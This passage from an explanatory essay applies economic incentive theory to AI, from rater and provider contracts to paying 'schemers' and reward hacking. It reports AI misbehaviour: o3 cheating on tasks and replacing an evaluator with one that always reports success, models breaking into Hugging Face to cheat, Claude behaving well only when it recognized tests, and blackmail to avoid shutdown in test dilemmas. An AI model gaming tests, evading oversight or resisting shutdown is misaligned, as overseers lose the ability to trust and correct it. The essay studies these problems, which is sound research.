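Conflicts between people who do rely on the same system fit the economics better. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 from another seller, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. Stocker and Lehr call such companies "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), and warn that users may not know they exist.

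### Raters, providers and workers

Much of the recent technical work studies the incentives of people or companies and treats the AI system as their product. Some of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. A rater who wants to influence the model may exaggerate their preferences.

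Suppose three raters score how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3 and 7. If the developers use the average, they get 4, but the third rater can raise it to 5, closer to his honest answer, by reporting 10. If they use the middle answer, they get 3, and he can't bring the result closer to 7 by lying. But 3 is a worse compromise if the developers want to keep the sum of the squared distances from the honest answers small, because that sum is 17 at 3 and 14 at 4. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the general problem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that making honesty the best strategy for raters means giving up some quality in the final model.

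Other researchers use payments, as Vickrey, Clarke and Groves (VCG) did. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses such payments to allocate resources among people who can say what they prefer but can't give it a numerical value.

Contract theory is more useful when one company runs a model for another. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the user is the principal and the provider is the agent. The provider's hidden action is its choice of model, and it pays the running costs. The user looks for the contract with the lowest expected payment that still makes the better model the provider's best choice. Suppose a strong model costs $3 to run and gives a good answer 90 per cent of the time, while a weak one costs $1 and does so 60 per cent of the time. If the user pays a flat fee, the provider will run the weak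 model. To make the strong model worth running, the user must pay about $6.67 for each good answer, since 0.9 × 6.67 − 3 is about the same as 0.6 × 6.67 − 1. The provider then makes an average profit of about $3 per request, which is an agency rent.

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) let the agent choose both a model and how much computing effort to spend with it. More effort improves the answer, but by less and less. They worked out the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the value, and found a threshold share at which the agent switches models. Suppose a weak model produces $60 of value and costs the agent $5, while a strong one produces $90 and costs $11. If the agent's share is *b*, it prefers the strong model when 90*b* − 11 > 60*b* − 5, which means *b* must be above 20 per cent. Just above that share, the principal keeps almost $72. At 10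 per cent, the agent would use the weak model and the principal would keep only $54. At 40 per cent, the principal would also keep $54, because it would be paying the agent more than necessary to use the strong model.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to pairs of real language models on two sets of test questions. They then had simple learning programs play both principal and agent by trial and error, and the programs settled on a contract close to the one the theory predicts. This supports the calculation, though a program designed to maximize its earnings is much easier to predict than a person or a company.

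Workers who train AI systems need incentives too. In April 2026, Meta began recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements as training data, and more than 1,600 of them signed a petition against it. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, model a worker who can shirk, help train the system that will replace him, or do his job while obstructing the training. The threat of dismissal works less well on him because his job will end anyway if he cooperates. A firm that pays only wages must therefore give him a larger rent, so it may automate too slowly. Gans and Landry show that the firm can solve this problem by offering a bonus for completing the training, equal to the rent he would have earned without AI, if he trusts the firm to pay it.

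A few researchers treat the model itself as the agent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) does so explicitly, but its principal sets the model's reward function, as designers have always done. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) considers personal assistants that work for the same user for weeks, and whose contracts can include how much memory they keep and whether they stay in the job. It adds the condition that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. Economists can usually take this for granted, but the paper proposes measuring the response.

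### Paying the machine

Some AI safety researchers now propose paying AI systems much as a company pays an executive. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) considers "schemers", systems that emerge from failed training with aims of their own, hide those aims and sabotage their developers' safety work. An early schemer would have little chance of taking power, perhaps less than 1 per cent, and a more capable model would soon replace it. It might therefore accept payment to reveal its aims, report security flaws and stop its sabotage.

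The payment aligns interests in the original sense, because it changes what the system gains by cooperating without changing its aims. Redwood suggests putting the money in a foundation whose trustees would represent the system's interests, since an AI system cannot sign a contract. Most of the money would stay there until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

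The share of resources needed to persuade an AI system not to try to seize everything depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of success and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept any guaranteed share above 1 per cent. If its satisfaction rises only with the square root of the amount, anything above 0.01 per cent is enough. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore favours making systems risk-averse, as a further safeguard in case their training goes wrong in other ways.

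The agency models assume that the principal will pay what she promised, and that assumption is their weakest point in deals with AI systems. The payment in Redwood's plan may come years later, and an AI system that confesses has given up its main advantage. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* also points out that developers routinely lie to AI systems in tests and control most of what the systems see. It calls for companies to state publicly when they will be honest with AI systems. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly.

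Researchers have already tried some small deals with AI models. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment and asked each model five times. Only two models, both Google's, reported any. All five reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified for payment. In one, the model wrote that the bounty itself was the problem, because it rewarded a model for making its faults sound important. Finlinson and West donated Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to alignment research at the model's request.

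Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried offering deals to Claude 3 Opus. They told the model it was being trained for a purpose it tended to resist, and gave it the option to object. It objected 75 per cent of the time in one version of the test and 85 per cent in another. When they promised to send its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models, the figures rose to 92 and 94 per cent. Adding an offer of money made almost no further difference, so by the standard of *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, money was hardly an incentive for this model. The researchers did donate $4,000 to causes the model chose.

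Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan of Redwood, who argues that a system doesn't need feelings to make a deal, as long as it acts as if it can make one. The article also raises the possibility that a bounty for evidence of past scheming would give a system a reason to scheme and save the evidence. The law professor Peter Salib, also quoted in the article, thinks that even a deal that goes as planned may be bad for the system, since its developers will probably modify it or decline to release it once it has confessed.

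Threatening an AI system with a penalty might work where paying it doesn't. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a system that cares only about making paperclips needs zinc, which people own. If the zinc is worth $100 to the system and costs $60, the system gains $40 by buying it and $100 by stealing it. A penalty with an expected cost above $60 makes buying the better choice, so the system obeys the law without caring about anyone. The model assumes that people are still strong enough to impose the penalty and willing to bear the cost of doing so. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines what happens as that balance of power changes. An agreement that suits both sides now may not suit the system once it is more powerful, and people may not know how capable it has become when they decide whether to let it grow stronger.

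## Did the lessons of gamed pay carry over to AI?

Anyone who writes reward functions could learn from the history of executive pay. Clerks, bankers and chief executives all found ways to collect a reward without doing what the people who offered it wanted. When an AI system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers intended, researchers call it reward hacking. Some of these researchers knew incentive theory, but it is less clear how many knew what happened when companies applied it.

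### What AI researchers cited

AI researchers picked up two warnings about measurement early. One was Kerr's article on rewarding A while hoping for B, which the Berkeley group cited in 2016. The other was Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. He was writing about the money supply, but people now apply the law to any measure that stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

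Dario Amodei and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to a cleaning robot in a 2016 paper on problems in AI safety. In an ordinary office, bleach use rises with the amount of cleaning done. If the designers reward the robot for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use is a good measure of cleaning only while nobody has another reason to use bleach.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar complaint about the scores researchers use to compare their own systems. One common score for machine translation counts the phrases a translation shares with human ones. This is a poor measure of quality, and a system that optimizes it directly can produce useless translations. The paper proposes learning the reward from users' feedback instead. Its short history of the alignment problem starts with Isaac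 Asimov's robot stories and goes on to philosophers and technical writers, but it includes no economists.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used economic theory, including Holmström and Milgrom's model of neglected tasks, but they chose a boat-racing video game as an example of a reward gone wrong. OpenAI had rewarded a system for points, and it circled around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. The same boat appears in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI. None of its 41 notes cites a study of pay, and the survey mentions neither Healy's study of bonus plans nor option backdating.

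Other AI researchers may have cited that evidence. But someone who learned about reward hacking from these works would get the general warning but not the details that research on pay had added, such as where in a bonus formula people cheat or how much a two-day deadline reduced backdating.

### Cheating without being paid

METR, an organization that tests how well AI models work on their own, gave OpenAI's o3 two sets of programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at the first set. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the second set, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated every time. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have suggested cheating and made it easier. Those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates are probably higher, because METR's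 two ways of finding suspicious attempts each missed some that the other caught.

On many tasks, o3 could identify its own behavior as cheating. When METR asked ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. METR then added various requests to the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times.

| Added to the instructions | Attempts in which o3 planned to cheat |
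|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's researchers | 14 of 20 |

With so few attempts, differences of two or three could easily be chance, so the requests may have had no effect at all.

METR had also offered people money for good scores on its tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat. It knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, although a few used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late. By contrast, o3 cheated even though METR's tests gave it no reward for its scores. METR attributes this to o3's training, where cheating had earned high rewards, and says the habit carried over to tests that resembled that training.

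### Thirteen models and their shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models from four developers on tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task, finding certain entries in a large log file, takes about eight steps when done honestly. o3 noticed a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the task honestly.

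The share of tasks on which a model cheated ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes whatever scored well more common. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its design and early training but later learned mainly from examples, cheated on 0.6 per cent. Thaman warns that the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The counts are small too. Each model seems to have attempted 180 tasks, 40 separately and 140 in chains, so 0.6 per cent would be one task and 13.9 per cent would be 25.

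Thaman then made the shortcuts harder to use. Cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 per cent of tasks to 0.8 per cent. The models' success rate on the tasks did not fall. However, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Written rules have had mixed results since METR's experiment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that a list of principles against reward hacking reduced it in programs that write code. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions during reinforcement learning only delayed and reduced cheating in the four models tested.

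Developers can also subtract reward when they detect cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), larger penalties cut one small model's cheating from 38 to 15 per cent on one set of programming problems and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. METR warns that such penalties also favour cheating that developers miss, and suggests fixing the scoring program instead.

Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks in 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

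### How a habit forms without a motive

A simplified version of reinforcement learning shows how cheating can spread. Let *x* be the share of attempts in which a model uses a shortcut, *a* the average reward from the shortcut and *b* the average reward from honest work. Suppose each round of training makes both methods more or less common in proportion to what they earned. The new share *x*′ then satisfies

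*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = (*a*/*b*) × *x*/(1 − *x*).

Suppose that on a hard task, honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the shortcut 90 per cent. A model that starts by using the shortcut in 1 per cent of its attempts will use it in 71 per cent after five rounds. On an easy task, where honest work also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the figure stays at 1 per cent. This may partly explain why Thaman's models cheated more on harder tasks. If a better scoring program gives no reward to four out of five shortcuts, the shortcut's success rate falls to 18 per cent, and the model uses it less each round even on the hard task.

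Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Neither calculation requires the model to want anything. In one harmless example, OpenAI built a reward for a "nerdy" personality that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them constantly.

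An executive, by contrast, wants money before anyone offers him a contract, and the contract gives him a way to get it. If a bank stops paying commission on new accounts, its employees lose their reason to open false ones. But o3 cheated even though METR's tests gave it no reward, because training had already shaped what it tended to do. Removing the reward after training doesn't change those tendencies, so developers have to correct the reward during training or retrain the model.

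### When a model does pursue its reward

A model is more like an executive if training teaches it to work out what its grader, the program that scores it, will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on unfinished versions of o3 that had received no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on two sets of invented documents, one for each copy. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

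In an earlier version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the other copy did so 24 per cent of the time. In a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack also responded much more to what it believed the grader preferred.

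This looks more like the shop manager, whose choices depend on how the owner pays him. Agency theory takes his self-interest as given, whereas o3 seems to have developed something similar during training. The developers also face the owner's old difficulty. While the grader rewards what they want, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that does what they intend, so they cannot tell the two apart by watching. The experiment worked by giving the two models different beliefs about the grader. It does not show how the finished o3 would behave after safety training.

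### Changing the score instead of the work

In another of METR's tests, which asked for a program that solved contest problems, o3 replaced the official evaluator with one that always reported success. This is closer to backdating than to opening false bank accounts, because o3 changed how the test scored its work, much as a false grant date changed how a share price determined pay.

Backdating, however, depended on secrecy and the executives kept the money, whereas o3 openly described what it was doing and gained nothing by it. An executive who expected to lose his pay and face prosecution would have had less reason to backdate, but a model that cheats from habit has no such motive to weaken.

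The practical remedy, limiting the opportunity to cheat, carries over better. The two-day rule made backdating rarer by leaving executives little time to choose a favourable date, and Thaman made cheating rarer by keeping models away from the answers. But some executives ignored the deadline, and Rogero describes models that looked for answers elsewhere when developers blocked one source. AI researchers seem to have arrived at this remedy through their own tests rather than from the options scandal.

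### Sounding aligned

Many companies announced incentive plans that they never used, and investors welcomed the announcements anyway. Similarly, METR found that AI models would promise never to cheat and then cheat. But the companies chose their words for an audience, while a model's promise and its cheating may come from different parts of its training. It may have learned to make the promise by being rewarded for good answers in conversation, and to cheat by being rewarded for high scores on programming tasks.

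*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a closer match to gamed pay. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. After researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

The developer, too, can appear to have solved the problem without solving it. If it trains a model on cases very like those in a safety test, the score may improve much more than the model does. This is Goodhart's law again, with the developer acting like a teacher who gives her class the answers.

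### Training the answer or the reasons

Anthropic had a chance to observe this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. Training data is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

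| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth of the material. Its effects also carried over better to separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall and training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic had seen something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved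 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The low misbehaviour rate depended not only on the subject of the advice but also on Claude rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

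A likely explanation is that an example of good behaviour shows a model what to do in one kind of case, while the reasons for that behaviour also apply to cases nobody wrote down. A reward function has gaps for the same reason a contract does, and a model that has learned why a behaviour is good may fill them better. This favours shaping a model's character over rewarding it for the right act in each case.

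However, the experiment did not directly test incentives against character. The figures in the table come from models that learned by imitating examples, without rewards, although Kutasov and colleagues say rewards had similar effects with the same prompts. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Good reasons would then have to compete with the kind of pressure that raised the use of a shortcut from 1 to 71 per cent in the earlier example.

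Other results suggest that character is hard to train reliably. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour can still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on beforehand. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks, where it scored about the same as after training on documents about badly behaved AI.

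In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two papers are compatible, because training on ethical advice can carry over further than training on test-like cases and still not far enough. AI developers have more influence over what a model learns than the shop owner had over her manager's motives, but they still have to find out whether the model will behave the same way in situations they did not test.
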